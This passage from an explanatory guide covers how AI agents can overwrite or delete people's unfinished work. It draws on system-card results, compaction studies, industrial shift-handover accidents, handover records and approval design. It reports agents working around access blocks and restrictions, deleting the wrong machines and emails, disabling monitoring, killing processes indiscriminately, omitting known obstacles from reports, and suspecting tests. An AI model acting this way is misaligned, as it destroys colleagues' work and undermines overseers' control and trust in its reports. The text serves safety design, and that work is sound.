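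Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' use of Sol. It never observed Sol reaching level 4. OpenAI suspects that persistence is part of the cause. At the highest reasoning settings, which its employees use a lot, Sol keeps trying for longer than GPT-5.5 did, and a system prompt that tells the model to persist can strengthen the effect. The cases that the monitor flagged in internal use included the deletion of the wrong virtual machines. OpenAI advises people to supervise the model's coding work, particularly in long sessions.

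OpenAI has since run the same kind of simulation for newer models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two of them with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Simulation | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 card | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 0.01% | GPT-5.5: 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra card, 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |
| Appendix to the same card, 50,319 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.131% | GPT-6 Sol: 0.083% |

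Only figures in the same row are comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.135% and GPT-5.5's 0.01% come from different tasks and different versions of the monitor, and OpenAI had increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from 6 to 11. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was 13 times as dangerous as GPT-5.5.

A rate of 0.135% is about one task in 740. A company that gave Sol 1,000 similar tasks a day would see such an action more than once a day on average. Not every such action would be destructive, because level 3 also includes disabling a monitoring system or uploading private code to an unapproved service.

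GPT-6 Astra's improvement is based on 34 flagged tasks compared with 73, so allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in flagged tasks remained after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

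### What the newest models' tests measure

Earlier cards reported the overwriting test in their model safety chapter, but that chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't include it. The closest result is from simulated workplaces with email, messaging, project management and sales software. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. With the policy that users get by default, neither model took any. OpenAI filled these tests with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, so they are closer to testing whether a model identifies the right target than whether it preserves the edits of a user typing in the same file. Astra's lack of destructive actions in these tests therefore doesn't mean that it would have scored 1.00 on the overwriting test.

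In another of the Astra tests, OpenAI placed models in work environments that blocked an action, for example by denying access, and recorded whether the models looked for a way around the block. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, but Git's refusal to switch branches is a similar block, and it won't protect Maria's uncommitted work from an agent that looks for a way around it.

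OpenAI also tested Astra in dots, its always-on agents, which handle one task after another in the same environment. The agents had to infer from records and context what each new task allowed. They moderately exceeded their task, for example by editing a shared document, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten. No sample had a severe outcome, but the trend suggests that a long-running agent should check whose work it is looking at before each task, not only at the start.

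OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the company's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Similar results on most evaluations don't show how often the models overwrite a user's edits. The omissions could matter here too, since a conflict with those edits is an obstacle the user needs to know about. Mowshowitz is less reassured than OpenAI because he considers GPT-6 Astra already rather misaligned and expects such evaluations to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

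Monitoring an agent's reasoning could stop some destructive commands before they run. OpenAI found that planned deletions and reversions were more explicit in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning than in GPT-5.5's, which made them easier to detect. The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning generally contained less evidence of misbehaviour. A monitor for lost edits should therefore also check the commands themselves, which is easy because `git reset --hard` can be recognised without reference to the agent's reasoning.

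### Separate folders

The simplest way to protect Maria's edits is to keep the agent out of her folder. A Git worktree gives the agent its own folder and branch while sharing the project's history with hers. Resetting the agent's worktree doesn't affect her uncommitted files. In the coding study that Yang and colleagues cited, agents with separate copies also completed more tasks than agents in a shared workspace.

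The agent's worktree starts from a commit, so it doesn't contain the changes Maria has made since then. If she has fixed half of a bug and asks the agent to fix the rest, the agent won't have her half. It may solve the whole problem differently, and she will discover the conflict when she merges the two branches. She can commit her unfinished work to a temporary branch first, but she has to remember to do it.

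A separate worktree keeps the agent's files apart from Maria's but isolates little else. Both folders may use the same test database, and an agent with ordinary permissions can still change to Maria's folder and run a command there. If Maria opens the agent's worktree to correct something by hand, the agent's next reset could discard her correction, just as a reset in her own folder could.

People and agents who share a folder can also commit each other's changes by accident. Git keeps a single list of staged changes, called the index, for each worktree. Suppose ten agent sessions work in one folder, and session 3 stages a payment fix. Before session 3 commits, session 7 stages a documentation change and runs an ordinary commit, which includes everything in the index. The payment fix is now part of a commit called "Update documentation", and session 3 has nothing left to commit. No text has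 disappeared, but if somebody later reverts that commit, they will also remove the payment fix.

If a person stages files in a shared folder while an agent is working there, the agent's commit can include them. Separate worktrees prevent this because each has its own index. In a shared folder, the agent can name the files it wants in the commit command so that Git leaves out other staged files. That doesn't help if the agent and the person have both edited the same file.

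### Snapshots and records of authorship

If the agent has to work in Maria's folder, a snapshot lets her recover from its mistakes. The tool that runs the agent's commands first copies the folder to a place where the agent can't delete it. The copy has to include new files, which an ordinary `git stash` leaves out, and perhaps ignored files too, although these may contain passwords.

A snapshot can restore only edits that were saved before it was taken. If the tool takes one when the session starts at 14.00 and Maria saves an edit at 14.10, the snapshot can't restore her edit after the agent resets the folder at 14.20. A snapshot taken immediately before each command that could overwrite or delete something would contain it. Like any other undo, restoring the entire folder can erase later work, so the tool should restore only the files or passages that the agent damaged.

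Snapshots limit the damage, but the agent also needs a record of authorship to decide what it may change. Git stores an author for each commit but not for uncommitted lines, so the tool has to keep its own log of every passage the agent wrote, with the text before and after each edit. The agent then treats anything not in the log as someone else's.

With such a log, the agent can carry out Maria's request to undo its work. It reverses its entries from last to first, but only where the passage still reads as the agent left it. If she has since renamed a variable in a function the agent wrote, the function contains work by both of them, so the agent should show it to her rather than guess what to undo.

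A log of the agent's changes is easy to get wrong, because agents don't make all their changes through an editing tool. One command that reformats the code can alter hundreds of files. The logging tool can compare the folder before and after each command and record the differences as the agent's, but if Maria saves a file while the command is running, her edit will be logged as the agent's too. When it's unclear who made a change, the tool should record it as Maria's, because she could lose an edit that is logged as the agent's, while the opposite mistake only means the agent asks her an unnecessary question.

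### One edit saved in two ways

Suppose Maria and the agent are both working on a settings file for the payment service. One line sets how long the service waits for a bank to respond, and another, further down, sets how many times it tries. The agent's task is to raise the waiting time from 30 seconds to 60.

| Time | Event | Whole-file replacement | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | The agent reads the file | 30 seconds, 3 attempts | 30 seconds, 3 attempts |
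| 10.01 | Maria raises the number of attempts to 5 and saves | 30 seconds, 5 attempts | 30 seconds, 5 attempts |
| 10.02 | The agent saves its change | 60 seconds, 3 attempts | 60 seconds, 5 attempts |

If the agent replaces the whole file, it prepares the new one from the version it read at 10.00. Saving the new file overwrites the person's edit with the old number of attempts, which is called a lost update.

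To merge the edits, the tool compares the version from 10.00 with Maria's and the agent's. Since 10.00, only the agent has changed the waiting time and only Maria has changed the attempts, so the tool keeps both changes. If both had changed the same line in different ways, it would report a conflict.

The tool needs the version from 10.00 to identify which changes the agent meant to make. If it compares the agent's file only with the current one, it finds two differences, including a change from 5 attempts to 3 that the agent never meant to make. Applying both as small edits will undo Maria's work, just as replacing the whole file would have.

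Many coding agents avoid overwriting a person's edits by using a tool that takes an existing passage and its replacement. The tool leaves the rest of the file unchanged, and the edit fails if somebody has already changed that passage. But the same agent can bypass this protection by rewriting the entire file from the command line.

### Shared documents that merge small edits

Document editors that let several people type at once need to merge everyone's edits continuously. Some use a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), which stores a document so that all copies that have received the same edits are identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. A CRDT for text typically gives each character a permanent identifier. An insertion refers to a neighbouring character's identifier instead of a line number, so it lands in the right place even if somebody has added a page above it.

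The main advantage is that the agent sees what Maria types before she saves it. Worktrees, snapshots and authorship logs all work with files on disk, so they miss unsaved text. The disadvantage is that the agent also sees half-typed lines. If it runs its tests while a line is incomplete, they fail, and it might then "repair" text that Maria is still writing.

A CRDT also doesn't ensure that the merged text makes sense. Suppose Maria and the agent both change the 30-second waiting time. The agent deletes the "3" and types a "6" to make 60, while Maria deletes both digits and types "45". The CRDT applies all the deletions and keeps all the insertions, which leaves 645 or 456, depending on how it orders insertions at the same point. Every copy shows the same number, but it is one that neither Maria nor the agent chose. Merging by line would have reported a conflict here, so it is often safer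 than merging by character for program code and settings.

### When a clean merge is wrong

The merged settings file in the table also has a problem, although the merge reported no conflict. Suppose the customer's payment page times out after 200 seconds. The original settings let the service try for up to 30 × 3 = 90 seconds. The agent's change alone would have allowed 180 seconds and Maria's alone 150, both within the limit. Together they allow 300, so the page can time out while the service is still trying to charge the customer.

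The agent chose 60 seconds after reading a file that had 3 attempts, so it based its decision on a stale read. A conditional write would have rejected the save at 10.02 and forced the agent to reread the file. Merging preserves the text of both edits but not the reasons for them, and because the save succeeds, the agent isn't alerted that the file changed.

The same problem occurs in program code. If Maria renames a function throughout the project while the agent adds a new call to it under the old name, their edits touch different lines and merge cleanly, but the program fails when it reaches that call. Tests often catch an error like this, but they are less likely to catch the 300 seconds unless somebody has written a test for the total waiting time.

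An agent should therefore treat a clean merge as a new version that nobody has checked yet, and review its plan as it would after a rejected write. It should also run the tests on the merged version, since each side passing separately is weak evidence that the combination works. In this case the agent would find the new number of attempts, and if it knows about the 200-second limit, it can work out that 5 attempts allow at most 40 seconds each. It should not resolve the conflict by changing Maria's 5 back to 3. It can set the waiting time to 40 seconds if its task allows that, or leave it at 30 and ask her which of the two numbers matters more.

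## Passing unfinished work between shifts and sessions

By the time Maria answers the agent's question about the settings file, the session that asked it may have ended. The new session, agent or person that continues the job has only what the old session left behind. Industrial crews have the same problem at every shift change.

### What makes a handover work

HSE's advice on handover draws on a literature review that Ronny Lardner wrote for the agency in 1996. *Pass It On! Revisiting Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2012) found little original research after that review, so the advice still rests mostly on the reasons Lardner gave in 1996.

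Crews should talk face to face because a listener works out the speaker's meaning from both the words and what they already believe about the plant, and neither person can notice a misunderstanding until the listener replies. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) cites experiments with small groups in which more feedback made communication more accurate but slower.

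Repeating the information in writing helps people catch some of what the conversation missed, but it matters what they write. At the British oil refinery that Adamson and colleagues studied, most logs were ruled diaries without headings. They recorded what had happened but contained little about what should or might happen next. The researchers and operators replaced them with logs that had fixed headings, including safety, technical problems and outstanding work. On Piper Alpha, according to Human Factors 101, the lead production operator had decided for himself what to note and pass on.

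Some handovers need more time because the outgoing and incoming workers differ more in how they understand the plant's current state. This happens after a long absence, between experienced and inexperienced staff, when the plant is behaving abnormally, when a safety system is off, and when maintenance runs past the end of a shift. Nuclear operators have reported that handovers get harder the longer the incoming person has been away. A handover on a 12-hour shift may take up to 30 minutes, but those that Adamson and colleagues observed took between 1 and 11 minutes. HSE advises companies to plan maintenance to finish within one shift, which removes the need to hand it over.

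When the outgoing and incoming workers look at the work together, both can check their beliefs against it. Aircraft maintenance crews are advised to walk through unfinished tasks, and control-room operators can go through their screens side by side. If the outgoing operator says a valve is open but the screen shows it closed, they can sort it out before one of them leaves.

The evidence for these practices is weaker than their wide acceptance suggests. Adamson and colleagues observed 15 handovers between volunteers and saw no misunderstandings, even though only one person took notes and no handover included every behaviour on the researchers' list of good practice. About three months after the refinery introduced the new logs, 71% of 38 people interviewed thought log-keeping had improved, and 66% thought handovers had. Nobody measured errors or accidents. The case for good handovers therefore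 rests mainly on the psychology of communication and on accident investigations.

Wilkinson and Lardner point out that when the same two people hand work back and forth, they need less explanation, but a mistake can last for several shifts because the person who made it gets it back unchallenged. Before a tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the control-room staff were mistaken about which pipeline was filling which tank. The day before, one supervisor had handed the work over and later received it back. An agent that resumes from its own notes can similarly get its own mistakes back unchallenged.

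### Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosion happened while operators were restarting part of a unit after maintenance. They had to fill and heat a 170-foot tower that separated a flammable liquid, raffinate, into a light and a heavy product.

The night lead operator filled the tower until its gauge read 99%, then stopped so that the day shift could continue. The gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet, and the liquid stood at about 13 feet. He didn't mark off any steps in the written procedure, and he left about an hour before his shift ended. The control-room log's only line about the job was "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with," where "pack" means to fill equipment.

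At about six, the day operator took over the control board from a colleague who had not done the filling and could add little to the entry. The day operator thought the entry meant that only the tower contained liquid, but the heat exchangers and pipes were also full. The day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift.

Other messages were missed or misunderstood that morning. Shift directors left a meeting with the understanding that the tower would not start up because its storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the operators. Later, somebody gave an instruction about where to send the products, but nobody wrote it down. The board operator took it to mean that no heavy raffinate should go to storage, so he closed the valve at the bottom of the tower. The operators outside thought it was about light raffinate.

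Feed to the tower resumed at 9.51 a.m., and for the next three hours almost no liquid flowed out. The reading on the badly calibrated gauge fell from 97% to 78% while the actual liquid level rose to 158 feet. At 1.14 p.m. the tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and six minutes later the vapour exploded.

Three contractor crews were still working inside the unit, and trailers for contractors on a neighbouring job stood beside it. All the deaths were in or around trailers, and the nearest trailer was 121 feet from the release, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005). None of the contract workers nearby was needed for the start-up. BP had a safety review that required managers to sign that non-essential people had left the unit and neighbouring units, but nobody carried it out because the coordinator responsible didn't know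 it applied.

Besides the poor handover, the CSB blames faulty instruments, fatigue, too few staff and a long habit of departing from the procedure. The 13 feet of liquid that the night shift left was not dangerous in itself, so the misunderstood instruction about the valve probably did more harm than the short log entry. But the handover left the day operator without a reliable starting point, and the written procedure didn't cover stopping a start-up halfway and having another crew resume it.

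Some of the paperwork was also false. A supervisor had initialled the instrument checks as complete when technicians had done only some of them, and a trainee had initialled other steps on his supervisor's orders.

BP already had better handover practice at its refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, where Adamson worked. The refinery had studied its handovers and written a policy on them. The CSB found no sign that Texas City had learned from this work.

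### The tank at Sellafield

A log entry can also change as people copy it. In November 1983, workers at Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant on the English coast, washed it out during annual maintenance. The environment secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told Parliament that a management error had then sent unusually radioactive liquid to a tank used for discharges to the sea (Hansard, 1983). Staff tried to move the more radioactive material elsewhere but only partly succeeded, and a significant quantity of radioactivity went out to sea, according to the Lords' Hansard.

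HSE attributes the discharge to failed communication between shifts. By the usual account, the written description of the tank's contents changed as each shift copied it into a new log, until staff believed the liquid was suitable for discharge. Each writer could have acted in good faith. Staff would have discovered the change only by checking the original entry or sampling the tank.

### What agents lose

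An agent's work changes hands in more ways than a shift crew's.

| Handover | What the successor receives | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed session | The old conversation or notes | Everything that changed during the pause |
| Summary in place of earlier conversation | A short account, usually by the same model | Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone |
| Delegated subtask | A brief from another agent | The user's own words, and the reasons and limits behind them |
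| New supervisor | A job in progress and its messages | What the first supervisor approved or forbade elsewhere |

A resumed session may retain its full conversation, but the checks recorded there date from before the pause. An agent that reads "No other users connected" in that conversation may act on it at nine the next morning, when half the office has logged in.

Delegation loses information in both directions. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space but leave Maria's test results alone, and the agent asks a helper to "delete old files in the results folder". The helper doesn't know that Maria's results should be kept. If it notices that one file is still growing but reports only "12 GB freed", the first agent doesn't learn about the growing file. The control-room operator who took over at Texas City had the same difficulty, because the colleague who briefed him hadn't done the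 work himself.

When a new supervisor takes over, the agent may know more about the work than the person in charge. The new supervisor may not know, for example, that the previous one approved a deletion by phone or told a colleague that the agent would be finished by noon. At Texas City, the experienced supervisor left at 10.47 for a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit replaced him. An agent should always know who is supervising it, and if nobody is, it should finish its current step and stop.

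Permissions are especially easy to distort during a handoff. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents' long-term memory in which stored claims lost the limits on their use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. For example, "Maria approved deleting the March logs" might become "Maria approves log deletion". Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

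### Instructions forgotten over long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model repeatedly worked around restrictions, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It trained the model to remember them, and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer runs. It also built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and let users see more of what a session had done.

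OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no figures. The replay tested the monitoring, so it doesn't show how much the memory training contributed.

Two of the missed actions could have affected other people's work. In one, the model found that a resource it had seen running was gone, then started logging in to other machines without a good reason. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, stuck searches were blocking its commands, so it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine. This did no harm only because the command timed out before it ran.

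OpenAI doesn't say whether the forgotten instructions were still in the model's context. If they were, training can help the model use them. If a summary had dropped them, someone would have to put them back before the model could use them.

### What summaries drop

When an agent's context is nearly full, the software that runs it usually has the model summarise the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. In 2026, several teams measured how compaction affects users' instructions.

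Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, modelled one experiment on a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails belonging to an AI alignment director at Meta. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. It deleted none in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 when given a neutral prompt such as "continue". The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

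In their wider tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. Current coding agents probably lose fewer, because most of the summarising models tested were small and much of the text around each instruction came from separate conversations joined together.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at real coding sessions. They took 269 instructions from 44 sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of them. But the losses were uneven:

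| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

If an agent loses a requirement about what to build, it can often recover the requirement from the code it has already written, but it can't recover a request to stay out of a colleague's folder this way, because obeying that request leaves no trace in the code.

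Repeated summaries lose more information. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt asked for constraints. Each summary started from the one before, as each log entry at Sellafield did. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the cheating began before the first summary.

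Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, provides better evidence on cause. He gave seven models a company rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was in view. When the models worked from a summary instead, they broke it in 30% of runs. For one model, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand and saw violations in 60% of runs, then put it back and saw none. His summaries were deliberately very short, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

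Violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. Models tend to refuse to disclose private data even when no rule forbids it, but nothing in their training would lead them to leave a particular server alone until Thursday.

Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by other models. An agent running GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek's model. So if a company tests an agent thoroughly and then switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, its tests don't cover the combination it is running.

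Agents can also repeat finished work if they lose the record of it. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a terminal, reports a run in which a wrong length setting caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The agents continued with a fragment of their history and repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Such repetition only wastes time in a private test environment, but running the same conversion twice on a shared database can corrupt the data.

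The most effective remedy in these studies was to keep instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, and attach the list after every compaction. The list kept 90% to 95% of the instructions, and models complied with them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen reinserted the rule itself after each summary, using about 47 tokens, and saw no violations.

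### The handover record

A handover record describes the state of the work for whoever takes over. The software stores it outside the conversation and gives it to every successor in full. The record needs to include at least the resources the agent has touched, any temporary states, the people known to be working, what the agent checked and when, and what the successor must not do.

In the example below, Tom has asked an agent to convert 40 tables in the billing database. The agent stops at 18.05 with half of them done. A new session will continue at 08.30 with Maria supervising.

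| Entry | What the agent recorded | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Task and authority | "Convert these 40 tables to the new layout, nothing else." (Tom, Tuesday 14.05) | Keeps the wording; confirms that Maria accepts the job |
| Resources touched | Billing database, identifier db-7f3a. Tables 1–20 converted, 21–40 unchanged | Reads the layout of all 40 tables |
| Temporary states | Nightly clean-up job off since 15.10. Failed-payment alert silenced. Restore both after table 40 | Checks both, and whether the reason still applies |
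| Claims | Hold on db-7f3a stays until the job is finished. Editing lease released at 18.05 | Confirms the hold; takes a new lease |
| People at work | Maria is editing the payment settings; told the agent at 17.40 that she would continue tomorrow | Asks Maria; looks for anyone new |
| Checks made | Tickets, calendar and database sessions at 17.50: no other open work found. No access to the data team's queue | Repeats all of them; asks Maria about the queue |
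| Must not be done | "Don't restart the billing application until all 40 are done." (Tom, Tuesday 14.20) | Obeys it until Tom or Maria withdraws it |
| Problems and guesses | Table 12 took an hour instead of five minutes. Possibly blocked by a report; not confirmed | Treats the cause as unknown |
| Next step | Convert table 21, then compare row counts | Starts only after the checks above |
| Way back | Undo script for tables 1–20, tested on table 1 only | Tests it further before relying on it |

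The successor has to verify every entry that describes the condition of something, because somebody may have changed it overnight. These entries cover tables, temporary states, claims, people and earlier checks. The successor should verify them just before making its first change.

Instructions are different because the successor can't tell from the database whether Tom still wants the application left running. A prohibition stays in force until somebody with authority lifts it. An approval needs confirmation if the supervisor or the plan has changed. In general, the successor can accept a warning without checking it, but not an all-clear. An outdated "don't restart" only makes the job wait a little longer than necessary, while a colleague could lose an afternoon's edits if "no other open work" is out of date.

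The source and time of each entry and the user's exact wording make this possible. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports that append-only memories did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed, and that removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. If the clean-up job is back on, the agent should therefore replace the entry about it instead of adding a second one. The old entry can go to an archive.

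Some agents already use structured summaries. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary template of Hermes, an open-source agent. The template has a field for the user's latest unfinished request, copied word for word, which is labelled the most important. That is probably true for someone continuing a private task, but on a shared system the entries about other people and prohibitions matter at least as much. The template also instructs the model to leave out passwords and keys. A handover record should omit them too, because more people will read it than read the original conversation.

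### When to write it and how to check it

The agent should update the record after every change, because a session can end without warning. Wilkinson and Lardner similarly advise preparing for a handover from the start of the shift. Ordinary code can fill in much of the record from the agent's commands, including the identifiers, times and leases, so the agent needs to write only the parts that require judgement, such as its reasons and guesses.

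Where the work stops also matters. HSE wants workers to leave an unfinished job in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. Compaction typically starts when the context is 90% to 95% full, which could be in the middle of converting a table. The software could instead compact a little earlier, when no table is half converted. Salle and colleagues found that two models with large context windows did about equally well whether compaction came at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, so moving it slightly should do little harm to the task. Compacting much more often would create more chances to lose rules, unless the software stores them separately.

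A written record is still one-way communication. To get the benefit of a conversation, the successor can summarize in its own words the database's condition, what it will do next and what it must avoid, before it changes anything. If the platform has saved the outgoing session in full, that session can be reopened at any hour to check the summary and answer questions.

Saving the old conversation isn't enough. Salle and colleagues found that agents that could reread their full history from a file did no better on their tasks than agents with only a summary. The researchers didn't measure whether the file helped agents follow the rules, but an agent has little reason to search for an instruction it doesn't know it has lost.

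Two sessions of the same model may also misread the record in the same way, just as a supervisor can pass his own mistake back to himself. A person should therefore check the new session's account when the risk is highest. HSE's list of difficult handovers applies fairly well to agents: a long pause, a supervisor new to the job, a half-finished change, or an alert that is still switched off. The billing job meets all four conditions, so Maria should read the new session's account before that session converts table 21.

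## Deciding whether to proceed, wait or ask

The earlier steps often leave the agent unsure whether someone is working on the system. A ticket may be on hold with no explanation, an engineer may not have replied, or the agent's account may lack access to the data team's queue. The agent can then wait or ask someone, as well as go ahead or give up.

An agent should stop and report if it isn't sure what it would be changing or whether it has the authority to do so. If somebody knows whether the work is finished, the agent should ask them. Waiting helps only if someone will answer or the work will finish in the meantime. If only part of the target shows signs of human work, the agent can limit its change to the rest. It can also start with a reversible change, if that won't interrupt anyone.

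### Weighing harm against delay

Let *p* be the chance that somebody has unfinished work on the target, *H* the harm the change would do to that work, and *D* the harm from delaying the change, with *H* and *D* both measured in hours of people's time. The simplest rule is to pause when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*.

But a pause only prevents harm if the agent learns something from it. Let *s* be the share of unfinished jobs that a particular pause would reveal. The agent should then pause when

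*p* × *H* × *s* > *D*.

Suppose an agent has to move a shared folder of sales figures to a new disk. It can move the folder back in a minute, but any job using the folder would fail. If the finance team were in the middle of its monthly accounts, ten people would each lose six hours.

| Situation | *p* | *H* | *s* | Expected harm avoided | *D* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating a test machine: wait an hour for a reply | 5% | 1 hour | 50% | 1.5 minutes | 10 minutes | Go ahead |
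| Moving the folder at midnight: wait an hour | 2% | 60 hours | 5% | 3.6 minutes | 6 minutes | Don't wait just an hour |
| Moving the folder at midnight: wait until 09.00 | 2% | 60 hours | 90% | 65 minutes | 30 minutes | Wait until morning |
| The same, but the old disk will be full by 03.00 | 2% | 60 hours | 90% | 65 minutes | 10 hours | Don't wait until morning |

An agent that considered only the one-hour wait would move the folder at midnight, even though waiting until morning is better. In the last case, the agent could move only the videos, which finance doesn't use, and leave the sales figures until morning.

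These inputs are guesses, but many decisions don't depend on their exact values. For example, the agent should update the test machine even if the harm were six times as large as estimated.

A check that can't be completed should never lower *p*. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a monitor that classifies an agent's proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. If evidence is missing, the monitor classifies the action as unknown, and in its stricter setting it blocks unknown actions as well as violations. Similarly, an agent that can't read the data team's queue should keep the estimate it had before it tried.

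### A separate bar for irreversible actions

The rule is unreliable for deletions because *H* is hard to estimate. Suppose an agent wants to delete a table, and two checks have found no activity, leaving a 0.7% chance that somebody is using it. If the agent thinks the loss would take 20 hours to repair, the expected harm is about 8 minutes, so it would not wait half an hour for an answer. But if the table holds the only copy of the company's tax records, the loss might be 5,000 hours and the expected harm 35 hours. The agent's queries may not reveal whether the table is that important. The delay and the data loss also often affect different people.

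An irreversible action therefore needs a fixed limit on *p*, for example 0.1%, that applies however harmful the delay is. It should also require a named person's approval. The owner's answer can bring *p* below the limit. Suppose that when somebody is using a table, owners wrongly say that nobody is in one out of 20 cases. An owner's answer that nobody is using the table then reduces *p* from 0.7% to about 0.035%.

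The limit of one in 1,000 is only an example. An agent that made 200 deletions a month at this limit would destroy somebody's work about once every five months, which may be too often. In an emergency, the person on call can accept a higher risk, but the agent should not make that decision itself.

### When people approve without reading

The most serious objection to all this checking is that it could hold up useful work and teach people to approve requests without reading them. Industrial permit systems have had both problems. In Riley and Weyman's interviews at small chemical companies, delay was the most common complaint about permits, raised by 40% of respondents. Most sites had trouble finding someone to authorise a permit, and some authorisers wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit without really considering the hazards. Riley and Weyman thought that fitters were unlikely to study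 permits for familiar jobs, which is dangerous when a job looks routine but differs in one important detail. Barrett and Scott found sites where the only precaution on every permit was to "work safely".

People who supervise agents behave similarly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar step. Nearly all of those requests may be safe, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

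The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But real incidents also involve poor approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that flawed user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but lets the agent run whatever that script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

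Developers also have good reason to keep agents from asking needless questions. In OpenAI's overwriting test, an agent that stops over a harmless edit and never finishes its task fails on the combined score, even if it was careful.

### Fewer and better questions

How strictly an agent checks before acting should depend on the consequences of the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An agent could then edit its own files without asking, and make a reversible change to a shared system as long as it told colleagues, but it would need a person's approval for a deletion.

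An automated check can take over much of the routine review. In the experiment, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed 11%, and it did no worse during long sessions. Within the company, it stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

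Reducing the number of requests isn't enough, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The content of a request also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval requests in current products show only a raw command on one line. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

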